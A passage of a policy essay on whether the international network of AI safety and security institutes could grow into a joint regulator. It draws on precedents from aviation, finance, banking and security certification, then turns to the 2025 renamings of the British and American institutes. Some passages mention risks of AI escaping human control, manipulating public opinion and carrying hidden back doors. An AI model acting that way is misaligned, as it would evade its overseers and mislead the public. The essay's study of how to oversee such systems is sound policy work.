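ControlAI wants the institutes to become regulators. The Tony Blair Institute argued against this in its 2024 report, fifteen months after Blair and Hague had proposed a national laboratory as the core of an international regulator. The report argued that the British institute should become independent of its ministry by law and advise the government, regulators and the public. It compared the institute to NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which people trust for their technical work, and warned that the institute could lose this trust, and the cooperation that came with it, if it had powers to punish companies.

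They did not oppose binding rules. The institute would monitor whether companies kept their commitments and publish its findings, while others enforced the rules. Existing regulators could handle enforcement at first. Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier models, and until then ministers could impose penalties based on the institute's evidence.

People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the report, although its editors noted that contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the institute "an incredible national asset" in a press release, *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* (Margetts, McBride and Mökander, 2024). AI companies have an interest in a tester that cannot fine them, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond their word. But that interest doesn't refute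 the argument, which is partly a prediction about how such companies would behave.

The counterargument is that a company can withdraw voluntary access whenever it likes, and has the strongest motive to do so when it suspects a test will go badly. The Tony Blair Institute conceded part of this when it reported that companies in other industries have often ignored voluntary codes that nobody monitored or enforced. The AI Office's experience also supports the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but not enough to satisfy investigators.

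The AI Office is also the only member that has combined testing with strong enforcement powers, though by December 2026 it had done so for only four months. Mätzler found its relations with developers cooperative in the year before its powers took effect, when every company knew the powers were coming. This fits Araujo and colleagues' suggestion that companies cooperate partly because they expect to be regulated if they don't. It is too early to tell whether companies have become more guarded since August.

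Each side is probably right about a different kind of help. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it cannot easily make the company's engineers explain why the model keeps failing to use a tool, or suggest a better way to test it. Institutes need the engineers' help to improve their methods. To stop a dangerous release, they first need to be sure of seeing the model, and a legal right makes that more certain than goodwill does.

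It is less clear that separating the two jobs would preserve companies' trust. If ministers can fine a company on the safety institute's evidence, the company has almost as much reason to be careful with the institute as with a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute suggested a possible model in the National Data Guardian, who gives guidance on health data in England while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the regulatory powers. But the safety institute's role would differ because it would supply evidence against particular companies. Separation would still spare it hearings and appeals.

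In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) used this division to propose a separate British regulator of frontier AI. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and Anderljung had also contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's report. The institute would remain a source of expertise within government, much like the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings would inform the regulator's decisions. Ritchie and colleagues thought the case for keeping the two separate would be even stronger if the Trump administration treated foreign regulation of American models as overreach.

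The regulator would oversee models trained with more than about 10²⁶ FLOP, or with at least a tenth of the computing power used to train the largest model at the time. Companies would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators and users. They could choose how to meet these duties, but the regulator could take enforcement action against companies that failed to meet them. It could also adapt its rules as the technology changed.

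Ritchie and colleagues warned that some companies might leave the British market, which is much smaller than the EU's, if British rules went well beyond what they already did. They therefore wanted to build on existing international commitments and on EU requirements. The Tony Blair Institute had argued that delaying a release only in Britain does little for safety, because most frontier models come from abroad, and that Britain would struggle to block a release worldwide without other governments. A country in this position has good reason to want joint authority, as the fourth premise predicts, but also to wait for the United States to move first.

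## Whether networks of national regulators have become joint authorities in other fields

Regulators in other fields have dealt with cross-border industries for much longer. Aviation authorities, bank supervisors and computer security agencies all formed networks without a treaty, and legislatures later replaced some of these networks with bodies that can give orders. These cases are the best available test of the fourth premise, that states will grant authority once joint oversight is workable.

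### What networks can do without a treaty

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, is the best-known theorist of such networks. In *The Real New World Order* (1997), she argued that the state was separating into its working parts, such as courts and regulatory agencies, and that each part was building its own relations with its counterparts abroad. Two agencies typically sign a memorandum of understanding, a good-faith agreement that needs no approval from a legislature. They can then share information and alert each other to suspected offences. Each enforces its own law better because offenders can no longer escape it simply by crossing a border.

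Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, explained how talk between officials leads to action. Within the network, regulators have only soft power, meaning that they can inform and persuade one another. Once persuaded, each uses the hard power that domestic law provides. The mechanism therefore depends on officials having such powers at home, because an official without them can only take the argument to a minister.

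Slaughter did not expect networks to become regulators. In 1997 she wrote that they did not seek power independent of their members, and she concluded her later book by hoping that they could create a global rule of law without central institutions. Her theory supports an effective AI network, but it also implies that such a network would make an international regulator less necessary.

Kal Raustiala, another American legal scholar, comes closer to the argument for gradual growth. Slaughter reports his findings on networks of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators. Strong regulators export their rules to weaker ones, which makes national laws more alike and often makes formal international agreements possible. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, trained hundreds of foreign regulators a year in its methods. If a foreign agency lacked the legal powers to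 cooperate as the SEC wished, the SEC generally asked it to obtain them through legislation.

That practice is evidence for the fourth premise, because cooperation between agencies created pressure for new laws. But the SEC was the dominant securities regulator in the world, and it was asking others to adopt powers it already had. The US center has no comparable powers over AI companies for others to adopt. It has contributed a method instead, since its draft became the main basis of the network's guidance on evaluations.

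Governments can also use a network to avoid a treaty. American antitrust officials promoted networks as an alternative to a global agreement on competition, because the United States disagreed with many of its trading partners and had much to lose in negotiations. A senior official in the Bush administration proposed the International Competition Network, which soon had members from more than 65 states. Raimondo similarly argued for voluntary AI testing as a way to avoid heavier regulation.

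Slaughter acknowledged that the networks varied too much for her to support her claims systematically, and that she was generalising from clusters of examples. She recalled in strategy+business that she had once been optimistic enough to describe networks as "a kind of panacea".

### Where networks struggle

The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier thought this optimism went too far. In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2009), a summary of a longer article, he argued that national regulators answer to domestic politicians and interests, so they cannot simply choose the best policy for the world. They also have little to bargain with, since a bank supervisor, unlike a government, cannot offer a concession on trade in return for one on banking. Regulators who disagree about costs therefore tend to settle on a weak standard or accept the one that powerful states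 prefer. Domestic companies then press them to relax it, and the network cannot monitor or punish regulators who do.

Verdier (2009) expected networks to do well on simpler problems, where states' interests converge. Suppose two countries need a format for recording AI tests. Both benefit from using the same one, and neither gains by switching alone, so their officials can agree on a format by talking.

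Limits on risk are harder. Suppose a strict limit costs the country that imposes it 3 units of lost business and makes both countries 2 units safer. If both are strict, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one is strict, the lax country gains 2 and the strict one loses 1. If neither is strict, both get 0. Each country does better by being lax, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual strictness to none. Unless they trust each other, they need someone to detect and penalise cheating, and Verdier thought networks could not do this.

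His case studies fit the distinction fairly well. Regulators in developed financial markets cooperated against securities fraud, and antitrust authorities reduced delays and inconsistencies in international merger reviews. Cooperation with offshore financial centres was much harder because lax rules helped them attract customers, so powerful countries resorted to coercion through other international bodies.

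Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) defends networks against their critics, citing achievements in bank capital, drug regulation and accounting standards. Both sides cite bank capital, because networks agreed on an important standard and then had trouble maintaining it.

### Aviation: a network that an EU agency replaced

An aircraft design needs a safety certificate before airlines can use it. European authorities were already issuing these certificates under national law. On 11 September 1990, they signed an arrangement in Cyprus to develop common requirements through the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a network that included countries outside the European Community.

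The JAA could write a code and recommend it, but could not issue certificates on its members' behalf (Ratajczyk, 2014, *Regional aviation safety organisations*). Each country had to give the codes legal force. Malta did this through an order under its Civil Aviation Act, which Transport Malta has published. The order let the minister grant exemptions only within the limits set in the codes. The European Community also made some airworthiness and maintenance rules binding in 1991.

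The members adopted common texts but did not apply them uniformly. EASA (2013) says that national authorities interpreted the shared standards differently, which raised companies' costs. EASA has an interest in this account because it replaced the JAA, but the industry had complained too. As early as December 1992, aviation associations met the JAA's board to discuss a single European airworthiness organisation, which they considered urgent.

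Governments first tried to create a joint authority by treaty. According to Ratajczyk, they could not find an acceptable way for an organisation outside the EU's institutions to make directly binding rules. Some argued that this would require constitutional changes and perhaps referendums. Also, under EU case law, the EU could probably let an outside body decide individual cases but not make general rules. Germany came to favour an EU body, while Britain, worried about losing more power to Brussels, still wanted a treaty. In 2000 the European Commission proposed an EU agency instead.

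The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002* finally transferred authority by establishing the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), with power to issue, suspend and revoke certificates for aircraft designs. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted the regulation on 15 July 2002. EU countries had to recognise certificates issued under it without further tests. EASA would also inspect how national authorities applied the rules, which the JAA's members had interpreted in different ways. The legislators stated that EASA would take over tasks that countries had carried out together through the JAA.

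EASA and the JAA coexisted for several years. Under the *Protocol to the Cyprus Arrangements*, signed in November 2003, EASA joined the JAA and cast the votes of the EU's national authorities on matters for which the EU alone was responsible. In March 2008 the heads of Europe's civil aviation authorities decided to dissolve the JAA, which closed on 30 June 2009, although its training organisation survived. European countries that had not fully joined the EU system had to make working arrangements with EASA, so they lost their place as equal members in the change to a stronger body.

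The JAA was a nucleus in terms of expertise and standards, because EASA took over its work. But SKYbrary's *European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)* notes that EASA is not the JAA's legal successor, and the JAA never acquired EASA's powers. Peters and Pierre (2009) studied the transfer and argued that an institution's development depends as much on whether its surroundings accept it as on internal changes. More than a decade of technical cooperation had created demand for a single authority, but only the EU's legislature could establish one.

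Even EASA cannot make laws. It can issue detailed technical specifications, which are often very influential in practice, but the EU's institutions adopt the binding rules. Ratajczyk found no regional aviation safety organisation with legislative powers of its own.

### European finance: committees that became authorities

Europe's financial supervisors came closer to turning a network into a regulator. They already supervised companies in their own countries, and they worked together in three committees, for banking (CEBS), securities (CESR), and insurance and pensions (CEIOPS). The European Commission set up the committees in the early 2000s to advise it and to help national supervisors apply EU law consistently.

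According to cep, a German think tank, the committees had no regulatory powers. They could issue non-binding guidelines, mediate between national supervisors, and advise on how groups of supervisors should oversee companies operating in several countries. Čulinović Herc and Braut Filipović write in *The role of CESR* that national supervisors could disregard the securities committee's recommendations, which made uniform rules harder to achieve.

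The 2008 financial crisis changed what governments would accept. On 25 February 2009 an expert group led by the former French central banker Jacques de Larosière proposed new European supervisory authorities. The European Commission (2009) supported the proposal as part of an effort to rebuild trust in the financial system. That June the Council of the EU recommended that the committees "be transformed into" authorities with legal personality under Community law.

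In a joint response to the de Larosière report, the committees themselves (CESR, CEBS and CEIOPS) supported the change to independent authorities with a key role in defining technical rules. The Czech National Bank, a member of all three, refused to endorse the response.

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the founding regulations in November 2010, and the three authorities began work in January 2011. As the European Commission had explained, legislators also had to amend existing financial laws to specify where the authorities could use their general powers. The authorities could draft technical standards for the Commission to make binding and, in limited circumstances, issue decisions binding on national supervisors and companies. The securities authority took over direct supervision of credit rating agencies later in 2011.

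This is the best precedent for a network acquiring powers of its own. It involved more continuity than the aviation case, and national supervisors kept the votes on the new authorities' main boards. But the Commission had created the committees, and their job was to apply EU law. The EU also already had institutions that could pass new laws, so the national supervisors did not have to persuade separate states to establish a common legislature.

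The committees had worked for years without binding powers, then received them less than two years after the de Larosière report. This timing fits Scholefield and colleagues' expectation that governments are more likely to share authority over AI after something has gone wrong. The committees' earlier work probably made it easier to act quickly, because the staff, procedures and working relationships already existed.

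### Banking: a committee without legal powers

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has had great influence without becoming a joint authority. The central bank governors of the leading financial powers created it by a simple agreement, and in 1988 they adopted a common standard for bank capital.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses before depositors or other creditors lose money. The 1988 standard required capital equal to at least 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank with €100 million of loans weighted at 100% needed €8 million of capital. If its supervisor accepted a weight of 50%, it needed €4 million. Two countries can therefore enforce the same 8% rule and still require different amounts of capital, much as two institutes can run the same benchmark and get different scores.

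The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the committee's decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus, and each commits to implementing the standards at home by an agreed date. Members include central banks and bodies with direct authority over banks, but lawmakers still have to act where a standard requires new legislation. In the EU, for example, the Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013 gave legal force to much of the third Basel accord.

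The results support both Slaughter and Verdier. Verdier wrote in Opinio Juris that the first accord raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s, and that banks then gradually persuaded national supervisors to apply it more loosely. He added that banking interests had largely driven the second accord, which tied capital requirements more closely to banks' own methods of managing risk. By 2009, the crisis had exposed the flaws in that approach.

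The Committee has since tried to address the weakness in monitoring. Its charter requires members to take part in reviews of whether their rules and supervision are consistent with the standards. A poor review can embarrass a government, but the Committee still cannot fine a bank or overrule a supervisor.

Basel is also an unusually successful example. Verdier (2013) noted that detailed rules on bank capital had long existed, while progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies had been negligible. If people writing about AI choose Basel as their precedent because it is famous, they may overestimate what such networks usually achieve.

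The Committee was a nucleus in that it supplied standards. Unlike the AI institutes, its members have agreed on numerical limits as well as methods of measurement, and have formally committed to applying those limits.

### Computer security: how mutual recognition works in practice

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, states accept each other's security certificates for products such as firewalls and encryption software without repeating the tests. A company that wants to sell a firewall to several governments can apply in one country, where an approved laboratory tests the product against written requirements and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

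No international authority issues or enforces these certificates. In an earlier version of the arrangement, Common Criteria participants wrote that each "should recognise" certificates from any participant authorised to issue them. They also let a country refuse to rely on a foreign certificate for products that protect classified information. An agreement on AI tests could make a similar exception for tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

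The members have also limited how deep a test they will accept. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's information security agency BSI, the present arrangement replaced the May 2000 one in September 2014. It covers certificates based on a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements for one type of product that experts from several countries have written together. For other products, it generally covers only the first two of seven assurance levels, whereas the 2000 arrangement covered the first four. Recognition is therefore easiest when a test is fairly shallow or the participants have helped write the requirements.

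More countries rely on Common Criteria certificates than issue them. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) records 18 countries with schemes that could issue certificates in March 2023, and 36 participants, counting both issuers and countries that only rely on certificates, by August 2025. Many of those that only rely on certificates gain access to tested products without paying for their own certification scheme. The AI network would probably have a similar imbalance, because few of its members can test frontier models thoroughly.

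Countries can also move from one group to the other. Britain stopped issuing certificates in October 2019 but continued to recognise those of other countries. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, and that there was little British demand for certificates. New Zealand made the same change in 2021. The arrangement continued after both changes, but if too many countries rely on others to do the testing, there will be fewer laboratories and less chance of finding a mistake.

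A certificate also covers only one version of a product. Since June 2019, the participants have archived certificates after five years. That would be far too long for an AI model whose developer frequently changes its safeguards or connects it to new tools. An AI certificate would have to expire much sooner or lapse whenever the developer made an important change, and each renewal would require more testing.

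The arrangement is only weak support for the standards sense of a nucleus, because its members have not become the basis of an international regulator. Their certificates have practical force mainly because governments and other customers choose to ask for them. A legislature can also require certification, but it does so under its own authority.

### How the AI network compares

| Network | What supplied binding authority? | Did members regulate at home? | Sense of "nucleus" the case supports |
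|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Aviation Authorities | The EU's legislature, in 2002 | Yes | Expertise and standards |
| European financial committees | The EU's legislature, in 2010 | Yes | Powers of its own, though by an act of the EU |
| Basel Committee | National and EU law | Mostly; some members are central banks without supervisory powers | Standards |
| Common Criteria | National law and purchasing rules | Not necessarily; they certify products | Standards, weakly |
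| AI network | Nothing so far; the AI Office's powers come from separate EU law | Only the AI Office, among the members | Some expertise and methods |

None of the four networks acquired binding authority by cooperating alone. In aviation and European finance, cooperation helped governments see what a joint authority would do, but they could create one because they already shared a legislature, which the AI network's members do not.

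In the two European cases, joint authority also arose partly from the failures of cooperation. Aviation companies wanted a single agency partly because national authorities kept interpreting common rules differently. European leaders strengthened financial supervision after a crisis that the committees had failed to prevent. The case for a joint authority may therefore be strongest when a network has shown that common rules are useful but has not made them work. If AI institutes agreed on a method and companies still received conflicting decisions, the companies might ask for a common regulator, though at present they receive few decisions from the institutes.

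The AI network could follow the Basel model, which requires no common legislature. It could recommend a limit on dangerous abilities, and each government could put that limit into national law. But bank supervisors already had legal authority over banks, while most AI institutes would first have to persuade their governments to create authority over developers. The example of two countries choosing strict or lax limits suggests why this could be difficult even if they trusted each other's tests.

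Common Criteria may be the most realistic model for the near future. The institutes could agree on requirements for a particular kind of AI product, recognise each other's tests of it, and leave governments to decide when to buy only tested products. The institutes would not have to become regulators. Australia, Britain and Singapore belong to both networks, so they already have some experience of such recognition. However, buyers' demands would do little to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model if it did not need their business.

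Writers on AI have usually chosen other precedents. Belfield looked to the IAEA, as did Blair and Hague. States established the IAEA by treaty, so it did not have to grow out of a network of national laboratories. The Tony Blair Institute used medical devices to explain mutual recognition, but medical device regulators can keep products off the market.

Allen and Adamson used aircraft to show that governments could share ways of measuring safety while setting their own limits. European aviation began much like that, but the EU's members later gave a common agency the power to certify designs. Allen and Adamson's example still fairly describes cooperation between countries that have no shared legislature, as is true of most of the AI network's members.

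The AI network is also young. It had existed for only two years by late 2026, while twelve years passed between the Cyprus arrangement and the regulation that created EASA, so its lack of authority is weak evidence that it will never become part of a regulator. But the European aviation authorities could turn to the EU's legislature when voluntary cooperation proved inadequate, whereas the AI institutes would need their governments to agree on a treaty or pass compatible laws one by one.

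## The renaming of the British institute and of the network

The network was less than three months old when the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June, and the network did the same in December. These changes matter to the argument for gradual growth only if the work changed too.

### The Paris declaration

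In the week of the British announcement, world leaders met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed a declaration supporting an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. Britain and the United States declined to sign, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The UK government cited concerns about national security and "global governance".

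That second phrase sounds like a milder version of Vance's complaint. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration, but Downing Street denied this. Twycross (2025), a minister, gave a different explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the declaration had not offered "enough practical clarity on global governance" or dealt with the harder questions about national security. On this account, Britain wanted a firmer text. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had apparently refused to sign for opposite reasons.

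Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Twycross said that ministers still intended to bring forward an AI law, which would have to fit "a broader global approach to AI security". They have not yet introduced one, so little supports the idea that they refused because they wanted more governance.

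Technical cooperation continued despite the refusal. Around the time of the summit, the network presented its second joint testing exercise, in which the British institute led the work on hacking.

### What the minister changed

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. Ten days later he explained the change to Parliament in a written statement. He wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". His department would deal with bias through other work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

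The institute kept its research on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks. Kyle also told Parliament that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. He had been blunter in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle also announced work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their weights were public.

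According to Kyle, the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, likewise said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute had focused on security from the start. This fairly describes its best-known tests, but its original remit was broader. Its founding paper listed harm to society, including bias, among the four areas for early evaluations. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* cited Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's 2023 statement that the institute would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Meyer pointed out that the institute had also invited grant applications on such topics. Ministers therefore removed a task while maintaining that the work "won't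 change".

### Reactions to the new remit

Birtwistle made the most detailed criticism. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) quotes his concern that Britain's main AI institution might now deal with "a far narrower set of concerns and risks". Birtwistle welcomed action against criminals but wanted to know who would study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. He also thought the change was out of step with public expectations. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that it brought the institute into line with them, though neither man cited a survey.

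The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised a different objection, that security usually implies an attacker, whereas a badly designed system can cause a disaster without one. The American group compared looking only at misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The objection would be serious if the institute studied only criminals and hostile states, but Kyle had kept loss of control in its remit, and that danger needs no human attacker.

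Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, worried about the closer ties with defence. She warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial checks "under the banner of security" might clear unreliable systems for military use. She also wanted testers insulated from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. A separate government unit handled that deal, but the British institute has since formed research partnerships with Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Khlaaf's objection matters for mutual recognition, because a foreign government that relies on a British test will want to know that the tester has no reason to please the developer.

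Others saw little to regret. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described the institute's role as broader than before, since it had taken on crime as well as extreme risks. In the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti argued that the government had changed too little. She complained that ministers were "doubling down" on a narrow focus on risk and called for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people use AI.

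### The institute before and after

The institute's publications since 2025 help settle some of these disputes. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder for people to oversee as they become more capable, although Meyer had reported that it no longer seemed concerned about AI escaping human control. It has also published a large study in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. AI's power to manipulate public opinion was one of the societal risks that Meyer had reported the institute was no longer watching for.

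Some of this work continues under another label. Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, compared the wording of the institute's public material over time. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Rachovitsa, 2025) reports that "societal resilience" replaced "societal impacts" and that references to "unequal outcomes" disappeared. Rachovitsa called the new term obscure and feared that the research agenda left little room even for societal resilience. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* describes societal resilience as concerning risks in real-world applications, and the institute's partnership with Microsoft includes research on it. So the institute still studies how AI affects society, but probably not whether AI treats some groups worse than others.

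Staff changes are also mixed evidence of a turn towards security. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior post in 2025. His interim successor was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) quotes the institute as crediting Beaumont with "rapid growth". His background fits a turn towards security, but the next director, Henry de Zoete, had helped to set up the original institute. The advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report.

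A budget of £66 million a year does not suggest that ministers are winding the institute down. It is less useful for judging the institute's priorities, because the same money could pay for research on fraud, weapons or loss of control.

The institute has continued to test leading models, as it did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It has also followed Kyle's instruction to test open models. It found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments therefore have less time to prepare before a dangerous ability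 that appears in a closed model reaches one that anyone can download.

The security mandate only partly protected the institute's relations with Washington. In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, concluded that the institute could no longer take such access for granted.

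The government has also moved the institute closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 it announced that it would abolish the science and technology ministry and transfer AI policy to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). This may give the institute's warnings more weight, but it does not add to its legal powers.

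Ministers changed the British institute's remit as well as its name, though less than several critics expected. They removed bias and added crime, and the institute continued to test for the most serious dangers.

### The network drops "safety"

The network's members first discussed a new name in Vancouver in July 2025. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, the head of South Korea's institute told Yoo (2025) that the proposal had failed after some members opposed it. According to Rachovitsa, Britain and the United States had proposed the change. On 18 November, she treated the matter as closed.

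Less than three weeks later the members changed the name after all, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US center hosted their meeting in San Diego in the first week of December, alongside NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported the change from a draft document on 8 December, and the UK government confirmed it the next day. Some later accounts wrongly date the change to February 2026, probably because the members published their points of agreement on evaluations under the new name that month.

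The UK government didn't explain how the members had overcome the objections raised in July. The choice of words may have helped, because every member could accept that it measured and evaluated AI, whereas a network of "security institutes" would have adopted the British view of the subject.

Britain also became the network's coordinator, taking over the lead from the United States. The coordinator was to help shape the network's work on measurement, and in 2026 Britain led the effort to turn the members' discussions into guidance. The announcement gives the coordinator no authority over the other members.

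The members' stated purpose changed more than their activities did. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), they aimed to address the risks of advanced AI and "minimize harm". The December 2025 announcement describes a shared effort to measure what advanced AI can do and argues that public trust will help people adopt the technology, but it doesn't mention risk. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wanted to "make trust the foundation of progress". The American aims were more openly national. According to NIST, the US center takes part to promote technical practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

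The network had spent its first year on joint tests, so "measurement" describes much of what it was already doing. The founders had also planned to work towards a shared approach to interpreting test results, but the July 2026 guidance leaves this out.

### Abandoning the route or keeping it open

Rachovitsa writes that the new priorities of Britain and the United States leave "a serious gap in international policymaking". She argues that a risk remains speculative until somebody has identified and assessed it. A government can tell its institute not to study a risk and later cite the lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing. This would undermine Belfield's hope that evaluations would persuade states of the need for joint oversight, because the institutes can't supply evidence on subjects their governments have excluded.

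Her argument applies best to bias and discrimination, which Britain did exclude from the institute's remit. But those who proposed an international regulator were mainly concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The British institute still studies all three, so its narrower remit does not by itself rule out a regulator for those dangers.

The opposite reading is that measurement is the part of the subject governments can still agree on. According to the South Korean director whom Yoo interviewed, the members decided in Vancouver that their countries' growing differences should not prevent cooperation on research. "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear," Rachovitsa quotes the director as saying. Beaumont argued similarly in December that because companies develop and deploy AI globally, the approach to evaluating it "has to be global too". All ten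 members stayed, and within eight months they finished their first common guidance. This fits Verdier's expectation that networks do well where states' interests converge.

But neither Beaumont nor the South Korean director argued that common methods should lead to a common authority. That step comes from the four premises, and the name changes affect each premise differently.

The British change has had a limited effect on premise 1, that shared tests give comparable results. Britain will have few results on bias to compare with other countries', but it still tests for the most serious dangers. Secrecy could matter more, because Kyle said in Munich that the government could not publicly discuss its results on models from around the world but would share them with allies. This might suit Britain and the United States but would be harder to extend to all ten members.

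The network's new name and purpose mainly concern premise 2, that comparable results support common standards. They cover methods of measurement but not limits on acceptable risk. The members had not agreed on limits under the old name either, but a body devoted to minimising harm could at least have described setting them as part of its job.

The new emphasis on technical work may even strengthen premise 3, that common standards make joint oversight workable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to research ways to verify claims about AI models, which an overseer would need. They think it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. In October 2026 the government said it would support British work on verification, with details to follow.

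Both changes count against premise 4, that states will grant authority once joint oversight is workable. Kyle assured his audience in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access", but a regulator of dangerous models would have to keep models that failed its tests off the market. The network no longer presents itself as a response to a danger, which was its best argument for needing power. Still, neither the institute nor the network had legal powers under its old name. Their governments gave up only a statement of purpose, which a later government could restore just as easily.

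Concern about security could lead to new law in another way. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers proposed to explore changing a cybersecurity bill to better protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI that escapes human control. They were also considering how to identify and report near misses. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But these ideas mostly concern the organisations that run essential services, not the release of new models. Narayan could only urge developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control.

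## The changes to the American institute's mandate

Most leading AI developers are American, so the United States can do more than any other network member to bring about or prevent joint oversight. In June 2025 the Trump administration told its institute to resist foreign regulation. A year later the administration began to review American models more closely, but it put security officials in charge and kept many of the rules and results secret.

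### The reasons for a new name

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The institute had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone, so he was probably complaining about earlier AI policy in general. The new center would be industry's main contact within the federal government.

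The department gave the center six tasks. The first was to write guidelines and help companies develop voluntary standards, and the second was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of their models. The center would also compare American AI with adversaries' AI, search adversaries' systems for back doors and hidden foreign influence, develop test methods with the military and the intelligence agencies, and represent American interests abroad.

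The center was to focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department did not mention loss of human control over AI, which Peter Kyle had kept in the British institute's remit four months earlier.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation took the change calmly, as he had the British one. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes him as welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) focused more on the sixth task and concluded that the administration wanted to extend its hands-off approach to regulation worldwide. Both were largely right, because the center kept testing models but now had instructions about other countries' laws.

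### The clause on foreign regulation

The center's international task is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". No other member government is known to have given its institute an instruction that conflicts so plainly with the hope for a joint regulator.

Read strictly, the clause does not rule out an international regulator. It concerns regulation by foreign governments, whereas the United States would presumably have a vote in a joint body. An official could also accept a particular rule as necessary. The center's role is only to represent American interests, while the president and Congress decide whether to sign a treaty or share authority. In practice, though, an employee with these instructions would find it hard to propose a body that could stop the release of an American model.

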